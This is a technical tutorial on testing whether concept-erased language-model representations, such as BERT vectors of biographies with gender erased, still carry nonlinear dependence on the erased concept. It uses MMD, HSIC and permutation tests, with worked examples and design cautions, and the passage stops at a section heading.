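# Testing erased representations for remaining nonlinear dependence on a concept: HSIC, maximum mean discrepancy and classifier two-sample tests

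## Background: what erasure can leave behind and what a test can show

Concept erasure techniques edit a machine-learning model's internal representations so that no one can read a chosen concept, such as a person's gender, from them. A representation is a vector of numbers that the model computes from an input on the way to its output. BERT, an older language model that erasure researchers still use as a standard case, turns a text into a vector with 768 coordinates.

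Such vectors usually contain more information than the task needs. The common test bed is Bias in Bios, a collection of nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained a small neural network to predict the gender label from unedited BERT vectors of these biographies. It was right 99.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. A classifier that predicts professions from the same vectors can therefore use gender, even if nobody intends it to. Erasure is one remedy. Interpretability researchers also use erasure to estimate how much a model relied on a concept, by deleting the concept and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

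X is the original representation, C is the concept label, and the eraser is the fitted function that turns X into the erased representation Z. Whether C can still be recovered from Z depends heavily on the predictor used, and papers use two quite different standards for judging this.

### Linear guardedness and independence

The better understood standard concerns linear predictors, which multiply each coordinate by a weight and add up the results. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues call it linear guardedness in *LEACE* (2023). Z linearly guards C if no predictor of the form $b + Wz$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, which ignores Z. This must hold for every loss function that is convex in the prediction, meaning that the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average of the losses. Squared error and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression both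 qualify.

Their central result is that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean vector. One direction of the proof is short. Within class $c$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L(b+WZ,\,c)\mid C=c]\;\ge\;L(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[Z\mid C=c],\,c).$$

If the class means all equal the overall mean, the right-hand side is the loss of the same prediction, $b+W\,\mathbb{E}[Z]$, for every class. The linear predictor's loss, averaged over the classes, is therefore no lower than that of a constant prediction. Conversely, if a constant prediction is optimal for cross-entropy, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to $W$ must be zero at $W=0$, which implies that the class means are equal.

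Belrose and colleagues use this result to build an eraser, also called LEACE. It rescales the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, projects out the directions in which the rescaled data correlate with C, and then undoes the rescaling. Among all affine maps that equalise the class means, this one moves the vectors least in mean squared distance. After erasure on the BERT biographies, logistic regression could predict gender no better than guessing the majority class, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

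The guarantee is exact and takes little compute to obtain, but He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that it holds on the sample used to fit the eraser and does not automatically carry over to new data. On the fitting sample, a fully optimised logistic classifier gives every vector the same score by construction, so an auditor can't use its failure there to predict how it will perform on a new biography.

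The second standard is statistical independence. Z and C are independent if the whole distribution of Z is the same in every class:

$$P(Z\in A\mid C=c)=P(Z\in A)\quad\text{for every region } A \text{ and every class } c.$$

If Z and C are independent, no function of Z predicts C better than a constant guess. Linear guardedness requires only equal class means, so the class distributions can still differ in spread, in shape, or in how their coordinates vary together. In this report, "residual dependence" means any such difference that remains after erasure.

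*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) distinguishes guardedness from independence. Independence means that the mutual information between representation and concept is zero, whereas guardedness means that no predictor in a given family can extract that information. The paper's example has four clusters of points in the plane, one per quadrant, labelled so that a linear classifier learns nothing about the concept even though the quadrant determines it. A four-class softmax classifier, which is a linear layer followed by a normalisation, can predict the quadrant, so its predictions reveal the concept. The difference between guardedness and independence can therefore matter even when the downstream model is very simple.

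### A small example with equal means

The running example is an even simpler case. Suppose an eraser leaves vectors Z with $d$ coordinates, and the two classes are equally common. In class 0 the coordinates are independent, and each follows $N(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In class 1 the first coordinate, $z_1$, follows $N(0,4)$, so its standard deviation is 2, and everything else stays the same. Both class means are the zero vector, so linear guardedness holds exactly. Z and C are still dependent, because large values of $|z_1|$ are more common in class 1.

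How well can anyone exploit this? With equally common classes, the best possible classifier picks the class whose density is higher at the observed vector. The other $d-1$ coordinates have the same density in both classes and cancel out. The classifier should therefore choose class 1 when

$$\tfrac12\,e^{-z_1^2/8}>e^{-z_1^2/2}\;\Longleftrightarrow\;z_1^2>\tfrac83\ln 2\approx1.85\;\Longleftrightarrow\;|z_1|>1.36.$$

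In class 0 the rule is correct when a standard normal variable falls within 1.36 of zero, which has probability 0.826. In class 1 it is correct when $|z_1|$ exceeds 1.36, or 0.68 standard deviations, which has probability 0.497. The rule therefore classifies about 66% of vectors correctly on average, and no classifier has a higher expected accuracy.

The one-sided rule "choose class 1 when $z_1>1.36$" is linear and scores 58%, above the 50% of a constant guess. This is consistent with linear guardedness, because the definition covers convex losses and the proportion of errors is not a convex loss. He and colleagues make the related point that equal class means do not make every linear ranking score uninformative. Logistic regression minimises a convex loss, so it would still assign a probability of one half to every vector and would not detect the difference between the classes. If $z_1^2$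 were added as an input, its class means would be 1 and 4, and logistic regression would detect the difference.

### What a statistical test reports

An auditor has only a finite sample of vectors and labels, not these distributions. A statistical test measures how surprising the sample would be if a null hypothesis were true. Here the null hypothesis is that Z and C are independent. It is false in the running example, so the auditor wants the test to reject it.

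Suppose the auditor has 100 vectors from each class and, before looking at them, chooses the accuracy of the rule $|z_1|>1.36$ as the test statistic. Say the rule assigns 50 of the class-1 vectors and 18 of the class-0 vectors to class 1. Its accuracy is $(50+82)/200$, or 66%. The auditor can use permutation to judge whether that is high. If Z and C are independent, every assignment of the same 200 labels to the vectors was equally likely. So the auditor shuffles the labels, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this many times. The shuffled accuracies centre on 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points.

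The p-value is the share of arrangements, counting the real one, whose statistic is at least as large as the one observed. An accuracy of 66% lies almost five standard deviations above the centre, so 999 shuffles will almost certainly produce nothing as high, which makes the p-value 1 in 1,000. The p-value is not the probability that Z and C are independent, and it does not measure the size of the leak, since a large enough sample can give a tiny p-value for a trivial dependence.

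The auditor rejects independence when the p-value is at or below a threshold fixed in advance, often 0.05. That threshold sets the level of the test, which is the probability of rejecting independence when it holds. Power is the probability of rejecting independence when a particular dependence is present, and it varies with sample size. For the rule above, at level 0.05, power exceeds 99% with 100 vectors per class but drops to about 61% with 20. With 20 vectors per class, the auditor would therefore miss the same leak roughly two times in five.

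Power also depends on the statistic, sometimes drastically. Suppose the auditor had compared the average of $z_1$ in the two classes. Those averages are equal in the population, so with equally large classes this test rejects about 5% of the time whether the sample holds two hundred vectors or two million. The test keeps its level but is useless for detecting this dependence. Interpreting a non-rejection therefore always requires considering what the test could have detected.

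The auditor in this example also knew the best rule from the start, but with real representations nobody knows which of the 768 coordinates, or which combination of them, might predict the concept.

### From single probes to tests of any dependence

Researchers usually don't know this rule in advance, so they train a classifier, called a probe, to predict C from Z. A typical erasure paper reports that probe accuracy after erasure is close to chance. High probe accuracy on new data is good evidence of leakage, but accuracy near chance is much weaker evidence of its absence, because another kind of classifier, or the same kind with better training, might have succeeded. In the running example, logistic regression fails completely, while a rule with a single threshold on $|z_1|$ reaches 66% accuracy.

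Real erasers have failed in much the same way. Some early methods trained the representation against an adversary, a network trained to recover the concept. As *LEACE* recounts, Elazar and Goldberg found that newly trained adversaries could often recover what the first one could not. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) reports a similar failure for an eraser that targets classifiers built on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. The method hid gender reasonably well from classifiers that used the eraser's kernel, but other nonlinear classifiers still recovered it, because changing the kernel, or even its settings, changes the features that the classifier uses.

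There is also no best probe that everyone could agree to use. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) tested the output of their own eraser with three kinds of probe: a four-layer neural network, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the closest training vectors. They used the biographies and two sets of tweets in which the concept is the writer's dialect, African-American or Standard American English.

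| Data | Majority guess | Neural network | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (gender) | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| Tweets labelled for mentions (dialect) | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Tweets labelled for sentiment (dialect) | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

Nearest neighbours is the strongest attack in two rows and the weakest in the third. On the mention tweets, the neural network measures a leak of under three points, while a much cruder method measures seven.

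Results from different groups suggest that the strength of the probe matters at least as much. Saillenfest and Lemberger ran an earlier eraser called KRaM on the BERT biographies and found gender accuracy of 56.4%, three points above the majority guess. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried several nonlinear probes and kept the highest accuracy. On frozen BERT vectors of the same biographies, the best of the earlier methods they compared, which included KRaM, still left accuracy about eight points above chance. Each group ran KRaM itself, so differences in settings could explain part of the gap. But Simai and colleagues consider the small standard network that many erasure papers use too weak a probe, one that can make erasure look better than it is.

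Whether an accuracy is "close to chance" also depends on the size of the test set. The best result that Saillenfest and Lemberger report for their own eraser on the biographies is an accuracy of 54.1%, against 53.5% for guessing the majority class. Their test set holds about 100,000 biographies, which gives a standard error of about 0.16 points, so the 0.6-point gap may well be a small but real leak. On a test set of 500, the same gap would be well within sampling error.

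Testing more probes helps, but even if they all fail, another probe might still recover the concept. *LEACE* gives the extreme example of a representation that could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form, so that it depends completely on the concept but no practical attacker can decode it. The paper conjectures that protecting against a general nonlinear adversary without badly damaging the representation is intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

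Simai and colleagues added a direct test of independence because probes can miss leakage and can also fit noise. Some of these tests use a quantity that is zero only under independence. Akbari and colleagues explain this quantity through a search over pairs of functions, one applied to the representation and one to the label, for a pair whose values rise and fall together. If the search covers only linear functions, it finds only linear dependence. Kernel methods extend it to a very large space of nonlinear functions and still solve it in closed form, without training a network. They need a limit on how sharply the functions can vary, because an arbitrarily spiky function could match the labels of any finite sample even under independence. For a class of kernels called characteristic, the search finds no such pair in the population only if Z and C are independent.

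That is a statement about the population, and a sample can be too small to show a dependence that the test would find with more data. Researchers have three main tests. A test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the kernel averages of the vectors in two classes and rejects independence when they are too far apart. A test based on the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) checks whether similar vectors tend to have the same label, and it also works for concepts with many values or a continuous scale. A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier on part of the data and rejects independence when the classifier tells the classes apart on the rest better than chance would allow.

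## Stating the hypothesis and preparing the sample

All three tests take a list of vectors, each with a concept label, and none can correct for a badly assembled list. The hypothesis "Z is independent of C" is too vague to test, because a language model computes many vectors for a single text, and independence could mean independence overall or only among people in the same profession. An auditor should settle such questions before computing anything, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the answers that give the preferred result.

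### Choosing the vector

BERT and today's language models are transformers, which compute a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. BERT's base version has 12 layers, so a 100-token biography gives 1,200 candidates for Z. For BERT, Simai and colleagues used the vector at a marker that opens every text, and for three other models they averaged the vectors of all the tokens.

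The choice of vector determines what the test result covers. If Z is independent of C, so is anything computed from Z alone. So if the average token vector is independent of C, a classifier that reads only that average can't recover C. The individual token vectors may still depend on C. Suppose a text's two token vectors are $v$ and $-v$ in one class, and $2v$ and $-2v$ in the other. The average is zero in both classes, but the length of either token vector reveals the class. The auditor should therefore test the vector that the next stage receives.

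Removing a concept is harder when the edited vector goes back into a running model, because later layers have other inputs and can bring the concept back from unedited token positions. Simai and colleagues therefore edited the final layer in their text-generation experiments. Editing one layer also changes the vectors at every later layer, so erasers fitted separately to each layer of the unedited model may fail when they run together. *LEACE* explains this problem and describes a procedure that fits the erasers in order, passing each layer's erased output to the next. An auditor of such a model should collect Z with all the erasers switched on.

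Testing several layers raises the chance of a false alarm. Twelve independent tests at level 0.05 would produce at least one false rejection with probability $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Holm's correction keeps this probability at 5% or less, even when the tests are dependent. The auditor sorts the 12 p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The first threshold is about 0.0042. The smallest p-value possible with 199 shuffles is 1/200, or 0.005, so 199 shuffles are too few.

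Alternatively, the auditor can run one joint test by putting the 12 statistics on a common scale and comparing the largest with the largest from each shuffle. Each shuffle applies the same shuffled labels to every layer. This test usually loses less power than Holm's correction when the layers are strongly correlated. Either method can miss a concept that is detectable only from a combination of layers. If an attacker could see all the layers, Z should be their concatenated vectors.

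### Keeping the test data separate

An eraser's guarantee may hold only on the sample used to fit it, so the test needs other examples. A simple eraser, for instance, computes the average vector of each class and projects out the line joining the two averages, which makes them coincide exactly on the fitting sample. If the auditor tests on that sample, using the distance between class averages as the statistic, the real labels give zero and every shuffle of the labels gives zero or more, so the p-value is 1 regardless of the population distribution.

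This can hide a lot. Suppose X has 768 independent coordinates with variance 1 in each class, and the true class means are a distance of 2 apart. With 500 fitting vectors per class, each coordinate of the estimated mean difference has a sampling variance of 2/500. The squared length of the whole estimation error is then about $768\times 2/500\approx3.07$, not far short of the squared length of the true difference, which is 4. The eraser removes a badly tilted direction, and the surviving part of the true difference has a squared length of about

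$$4-\frac{4^2}{4+3.07}\approx1.74.$$

The class means are still 1.32 apart, so the best linear classifier would be right on about 75% of new vectors. With 50,000 fitting vectors per class, the same calculation gives 53.5%, which is much closer to chance but still above it.

A kernel statistic computed on the fitting data will tend to be too small, though it is not forced to zero in this way. The problem is worse when the eraser's training loss contains HSIC, because the test would then measure the same quantity that training reduced. Simai and colleagues used such a loss, and they ran their independence test on held-out data.

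Choosing the kernel on the test data causes the opposite error. If the auditor tries many kernels and keeps the one that best separates the real classes, the test statistic is inflated for the real labels relative to the shuffled ones, and the test rejects too often. *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) gives two valid remedies, which are to choose the kernel on a separate split or to repeat the whole selection inside every permutation. Repeating the fit inside every permutation doesn't work for an eraser fitted to the test data, because refitting it to shuffled labels would simulate the case where X never depended on the concept, and X is known to depend on it.

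The auditor needs three disjoint sets of examples, one for fitting the eraser, one for choosing the kernel and one for the test. The result applies only to that fitted eraser, so another run of the same method with a different random seed would need its own test.

### Texts that share an author

Shuffling individual labels assumes that the examples are independent. Tweets by one author usually aren't independent, because they share topics, vocabulary and punctuation habits that may have nothing to do with the concept.

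Suppose an auditor has 40 tweets from each of 50 authors, 25 authors per dialect, and compares the average of one coordinate of Z between the dialects. The coordinate is in fact independent of dialect, but 10% of its variance comes from differences between authors. The real labels keep each author's tweets together, so the difference in averages has variance

$$2\left(\frac{0.1}{25}+\frac{0.9}{1000}\right)=0.0098.$$

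Shuffling tweet by tweet spreads every author over both classes, so the variance of the shuffled differences is about $2/1000=0.002$. The standard deviation of the real difference is about 2.2 times that of the shuffled differences. A test at level 0.05 would therefore reject about 38% of the time, and each time the auditor would report a leak that isn't there.

The remedy is to shuffle labels between authors, so that all the tweets by one author always carry the same label. The effective sample size is then closer to the number of authors than to the number of tweets. With six authors, three per class, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two classes leaves a statistic such as MMD unchanged, so the p-value can never fall below 0.1, however many tweets each author wrote. Authors should also contribute similar numbers of tweets, because otherwise a difference in how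 much the two groups write can look like a leak. The data should also be split by author, so that no one whose tweets helped to fit the eraser appears in the test set.

Some data are grouped in more than one way, such as tweets that can share an author or a conversation. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) develops permutation tests for regression with overlapping groups. In its simulations, two other methods began to reject too often as the errors became more strongly correlated, while the permutation test's rejection rate stayed below 5%. These tests are for regression coefficients, so an auditor would have to adapt them to a kernel statistic.

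Author-level shuffling doesn't work when the label changes from token to token, as a part-of-speech tag does. The simplest solution is to draw one token from each document, but this discards most of the data. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga, 2026) presents an HSIC test for long ordered sequences that allows nearby observations to depend on each other. The test requires the sequence to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same throughout, and the dependence to fade with distance. The paper's condition for this fading covers some simple time-series models that the usual conditions exclude. The test replaces shuffling with a wild bootstrap, which imitates the null hypothesis by giving the observations random weights. The bootstrap's guarantee holds as the sequence grows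 long, whereas a valid permutation test controls the level at any sample size. The method suits a continuous stream of tokens better than a collection of tweets from 50 people.

### Independence overall or within a profession

The eraser's user normally wants to keep something, and what they want to keep may itself be related to the concept. Consider 1,000 invented biographies:

| | Women | Men |
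|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 400 | 100 |
| Surgeons | 100 | 400 |

If Z still identifies the profession perfectly, guessing "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon will be right 80% of the time. Z therefore can't be independent of gender, even if the eraser has removed all other information about gender.

Full independence between Z and gender would limit how accurately profession can be predicted from Z. Any classifier using Z would have to predict "nurse" at the same rate for women and men. If that rate is one half, at least 150 of the 400 female nurses are misclassified as surgeons, and at least 150 of the 400 male surgeons as nurses. Those 300 errors among 1,000 people limit accuracy to 70%, and no other rate allows higher accuracy. If an erased representation passes an independence test but still allows 90% accuracy on profession, the test was too weak to detect the remaining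 dependence.

The same conflict arises in real data. In prompts that Simai and colleagues labelled as toxic or not, topic alone predicted toxicity 71.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They also simulated data with one coordinate tied to the concept and two unrelated to it. As they strengthened the tie, their eraser kept the concept hidden and preserved the two unrelated coordinates, but it preserved less and less of the tied one.

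An auditor who accepts that profession stays in Z can test a different null hypothesis, that Z is independent of C given the task label Y:

$$P(Z\in A\mid C=c,\,Y=y)=P(Z\in A\mid Y=y)\quad\text{for all } A,\ c,\ y.$$

This condition allows Z to reveal gender only as far as profession does. Among nurses, for example, the vectors of women and men must have the same distribution. A Z that recorded only profession would satisfy it. The condition corresponds to equalised odds, a fairness criterion that requires a classifier's predictions to be independent of gender among people with the same true profession.

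Neither hypothesis implies the other. If gender and profession were unrelated and evenly split, Z could record only whether a person was in the group of female nurses and male surgeons or the group of male nurses and female surgeons. Z alone would then give no information about gender, but anyone who also knew the person's profession could work out their gender with certainty. The auditor needs the unconditional hypothesis if the aim is that nobody who sees Z can infer gender. The conditional one fits if the aim is that women and men in the same profession get the same treatment.

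Erasure can do well across the whole sample and poorly within each profession. In the BERT biographies, *LEACE* measured the gap between genders in how often a classifier correctly recognised a profession. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after linear erasure, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, even though these were linearly guarded. Akbari and colleagues likewise found that earlier nonlinear erasers left women and men distinguishable within each profession.

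For a task label with a few values, the conditional test is only slightly harder to run. The auditor shuffles gender among the nurses and, separately, among the surgeons, so each profession keeps its own numbers of women and men. The auditor computes the p-value as before, using only these shuffles. This works because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, Z and C are independent within each group under the null hypothesis, so the ordinary argument for shuffling applies there. A natural statistic is HSIC or MMD computed within each profession and summed. Professions with only one gender contribute nothing, and very small ones contribute little.

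### When the task label is continuous

If Y is a salary or a toxicity score, almost every example has its own value of Y and there is nobody to swap labels with. Better methods can't fully remove this difficulty. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that if a test's false rejection rate is at most $\alpha$ for every distribution in which conditional independence holds, its power is at most $\alpha$ against every distribution in which it fails:

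$$\sup_{P:\;Z\perp C\mid Y}\Pr_P(\text{reject})\le\alpha\;\Longrightarrow\;\Pr_Q(\text{reject})\le\alpha\ \text{ whenever } Z\not\perp C\mid Y \text{ under } Q.$$

Such a test is no better than rejecting at random. The theorem holds at every sample size, and it applies even if C has only two values, provided Y is continuous. Unconditional tests avoid this problem because shuffling always controls their level.

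*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why conditional independence is hard to test. Two variables each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Y plus separate random noise. They are independent given Y, since Y determines the digit. But an analyst who treats Y as an ordinary number will see two strongly related variables and a Y that seems irrelevant. Any real conditional dependence has a conditionally independent counterpart of this kind that the test cannot distinguish from it.

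The auditor therefore must make an assumption, usually that the distributions of Z and C change smoothly with Y. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, analysed sorting examples into bins with similar Y and shuffling the labels within each bin. Wide bins cause false rejections because Z and C can both change with Y inside a bin, while narrow bins leave few labels to swap. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, let the analyst form the bins after seeing Y, but not Z or C. They show that under smoothness, even using bins of two neighbouring examples loses at most a constant factor of power.

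Other tests predict Z and C from Y and check whether the prediction errors are related. Imperfect predictions can leave traces of Y in both sets of errors, leading to false rejections. In two synthetic settings, He, Pogodin and colleagues found that a standard kernel test of this kind rejected true null hypotheses 21% and 10% of the time, and they warn that splitting the sample is not enough to fix this. Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez (2026), in *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure*, let the analyst use any suitable regression method, including tree-based ones, which often controlled false rejections better in their simulations. Their guarantee still requires the prediction errors to shrink fast enough as the sample grows. The test also averages over Y, so it can miss a dependence that is positive at low values of Y and equally negative at high ones. If a few categories of Y are enough,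 defining them in advance and testing within them is safer.

### What the labels stand for

A test checks for dependence on the labels in the file, which may differ from the concept in the paper's title. Papers that use the tweet data often describe the erased concept as race, but Simai and colleagues point out that the labels are proxies based on dialect and that the people who wrote the tweets did not report their own race. A non-rejection would therefore be evidence only about dialect, and Z could still reveal race through place names or topics that don't vary with dialect. For its experiments on part of speech in large language models, *LEACE* used tags generated by another model, so that model's mistakes would affect a test on those labels.

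Random mistakes make leaks harder to find. If the classes are equally common and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped at random, the difference between the two labelled distributions shrinks to

$$\tilde P_1-\tilde P_0=(1-2\varepsilon)(P_1-P_0).$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, MMD falls to 80% of its true value, and squared MMD to 64%. In the variance example, the best achievable accuracy against the recorded labels drops from 66% to about 63%, and the rule $|z_1|>1.36$ requires roughly 1.6 times as many vectors for the same power.

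Random labeling mistakes don't cause false rejections because they can't create a dependence, but mistakes related to the text can. For example, if annotators mark a writer as male more often when the biography is short, and Z records length, the test may detect the annotators' habit even when Z is independent of actual gender. Checking a sample of labels by hand, separately for different kinds of text, helps distinguish random mistakes from those related to the text.

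### Checklist before computing a statistic

- Write down the layer, token position and pooling, and collect the vectors with every eraser running. For several layers, choose Holm's correction or a joint test now.
- Set aside test examples that played no part in fitting the eraser or choosing the kernel, and keep each author or document on one side of the split.
- Count the independent authors or documents, and shuffle labels at that level.
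- State whether independence should hold overall or given a task label. If it is given a task label, shuffle within its categories, or state the smoothness assumption.
- Record who or what produced the labels, estimate their error rate, and word the conclusion in terms of what they measure.

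## Computing MMD, HSIC and a permutation p-value

The auditor needs a statistic that grows when Z depends on C, and a way to judge whether its value is unusually large. In the variance example, comparing the class averages of $z_1^2$ would reveal the leak, but an auditor rarely knows which function to try. MMD and HSIC compare the averages of a very large family of functions at once. Arthur Gretton and colleagues developed both statistics from 2005 on, and *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2013) sets them out in a single framework.

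### MMD from kernel averages

The Gaussian kernel $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/\gamma^2)$ equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by the bandwidth $\gamma$. For each class, take the average similarity between a fixed point $z$ and the members of the class:

$$\mu_c(z)=\mathbb{E}[k(Z,z)\mid C=c].$$

This function is high where the class is dense, like a smoothed histogram. The difference $\mu_0-\mu_1$, called the witness function, is positive where class 0 is denser and negative where class 1 is denser.

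MMD measures how large the witness function is. Every kernel has an associated space of functions, built from weighted sums of kernel bumps, and a norm $\|f\|$ that is larger for more jagged functions. MMD is the biggest difference in class averages that any function of norm at most 1 can achieve:

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\sup_{\|f\|\le1}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(Z)\mid C=0]-\mathbb{E}[f(Z)\mid C=1]\big)=\|\mu_0-\mu_1\|.$$

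The search has a closed-form answer because, in this space, the class average of $f$ is the inner product of $f$ with $\mu_c$. The difference in averages is then the inner product of $f$ with $\mu_0-\mu_1$, which is largest when $f$ points in the same direction as the witness function. Expanding the squared norm leaves only averages of the kernel:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(Z_0,Z_0')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Z_1,Z_1')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(Z_0,Z_1),$$

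where $Z_0,Z_0'$ are independent draws from class 0 and $Z_1,Z_1'$ from class 1. If vectors resemble their own class more than the other one, MMD is positive.

MMD also has an average-case interpretation. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, consider a random function drawn from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) whose covariance is the kernel. MMD is the root mean square, over all such functions, of the difference between the function's averages in the two classes.

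In the variance example, these averages can be computed exactly. If Z is the single coordinate $z_1$ and $\gamma^2=4$, the difference between two independent draws is normal with variance $v$, and the draws' average similarity is $(1+2v/\gamma^2)^{-1/2}$. The average similarity is 0.707 within class 0, 0.447 within class 1 and 0.535 between the classes, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx0.085$.

From a sample of $n_0$ vectors $x_i$ in class 0 and $n_1$ vectors $y_j$ in class 1, the simplest estimate replaces each expectation by an average:

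$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_b=\frac1{n_0^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac1{n_1^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac2{n_0n_1}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

This estimator is never negative, and it is biased upwards because the first two sums include each vector's similarity to itself, which is always 1. In the variance example the bias is $(1-0.707)/n_0+(1-0.447)/n_1$. With 100 vectors per class that adds about 0.008 to the true 0.085, and with 20 per class it adds 0.042, half as much again. The unbiased estimator leaves out the self-pairs:

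$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_u=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)}{n_0(n_0-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}k(y_i,y_j)}{n_1(n_1-1)}-\frac{2}{n_0n_1}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The unbiased estimator of squared MMD can be negative, even though it estimates a squared distance. Choosing between the biased and unbiased estimators often doesn't matter for a permutation test. When the classes are equally large and the kernel is Gaussian, both estimators increase with the total similarity of same-class pairs, so they rank the shuffles identically.

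### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. With the linear kernel $k(x,y)=x^\top y$, MMD is the distance between the class means, so it is zero for every linearly guarded representation. The kernel $(1+x^\top y)^2$ also compares variances and covariances, but it can't distinguish two distributions that have the same means, variances and covariances but differ in shape.

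A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions have the same average function $\mu$. With such a kernel, MMD is zero only when the two class distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth.

This guarantee applies only to populations. With a Gaussian kernel, the biased estimate is positive for any two samples that contain different vectors, even if both came from the same distribution. The error of the usual MMD estimators shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, and Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026) proved in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* that no estimator has a faster worst-case rate, under mild conditions on the kernel. An auditor should therefore expect to need on the order of 10,000 vectors to distinguish an MMD of 0.01 from zero, with a constant factor that depends on the kernel and the data.

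The value of the statistic is also a poor measure of how much leaks. Dividing every vector by ten would hide nothing, but MMD at a fixed bandwidth would fall sharply because the vectors would all be close together relative to the bandwidth. Simai and colleagues rescale every vector to length 1 before computing the HSIC term in their training loss, so that their eraser can't lower the loss by shrinking the vectors.

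### HSIC from covariances

HSIC starts from the covariance between two variables. Suppose first that the label is one-hot, a vector with a 1 in the position of the example's class and 0 elsewhere. The covariances between the coordinates of Z and those of the label form a matrix whose entries are all zero exactly when the class means of Z are equal. The sum of the squared entries therefore measures linear dependence.

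To detect nonlinear dependence, replace Z by a much longer list of features $\phi(Z)$, chosen so that the inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$ is $k(x,y)$. For the Gaussian kernel this list is infinite. Do the same for the label, with features $\psi(C)$ and a label kernel $l$. The table of covariances between the two lists is the cross-covariance operator, and HSIC is the sum of its squared entries:

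$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\big\|\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)\otimes\psi(C)]-\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\psi(C)]\big\|^2.$$

If both functions have norm 1, the search over pairs of functions that Akbari and colleagues describe finds the largest singular value of this operator. The next singular value is the greatest covariance among pairs orthogonal to the first, and so on. HSIC is the sum of the squares of all the singular values, so several weak dependences can add up. With $K$ classes and one-hot labels, at most $K-1$ singular values are nonzero, so a binary concept has at most one. The function of Z that corresponds to this singular value is the MMD witness function, up to scale.

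Nobody has to write out the infinite list of features. Put the features of the $n$ examples into the rows of matrices $\Phi$ and $\Psi$, and let $H=I-\frac1n\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, the matrix that subtracts the mean from each column. The sample covariance table is $\Phi^\top H\Psi/n$, and the sum of its squared entries is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac1{n^2}\operatorname{trace}(\Psi^\top H\Phi\Phi^\top H\Psi)=\frac1{n^2}\operatorname{trace}(KHLH).$$

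The Gram matrices $K=\Phi\Phi^\top$ and $L=\Psi\Psi^\top$ contain the kernel values between all pairs of vectors and all pairs of labels, respectively. This HSIC estimator is biased upwards, like the first MMD estimator.

HSIC can also be read as a squared MMD between two populations of (vector, label) pairs, the real pairs and pairs whose labels come from unrelated examples. An auditor could shuffle the labels once to produce the second population, then compute MMD. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) shows that HSIC in effect uses every possible shuffle, and that this gives the estimate with the lowest variance. If both kernels are characteristic, population HSIC is zero only when the vectors and labels are independent. The one-hot label kernel is characteristic because the average of the one-hot vectors is the list of class shares.

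Papers don't always report HSIC on the same scale. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues, for instance, use the name for the square root of the quantity above. Statisticians often use distance covariance, which is built from Euclidean distances between vectors instead of a Gaussian kernel. Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that squared distance covariance is four times HSIC with a suitable pair of kernels, so a distance-covariance test is an HSIC test with a different kernel.

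### Why the two tests agree for a discrete concept

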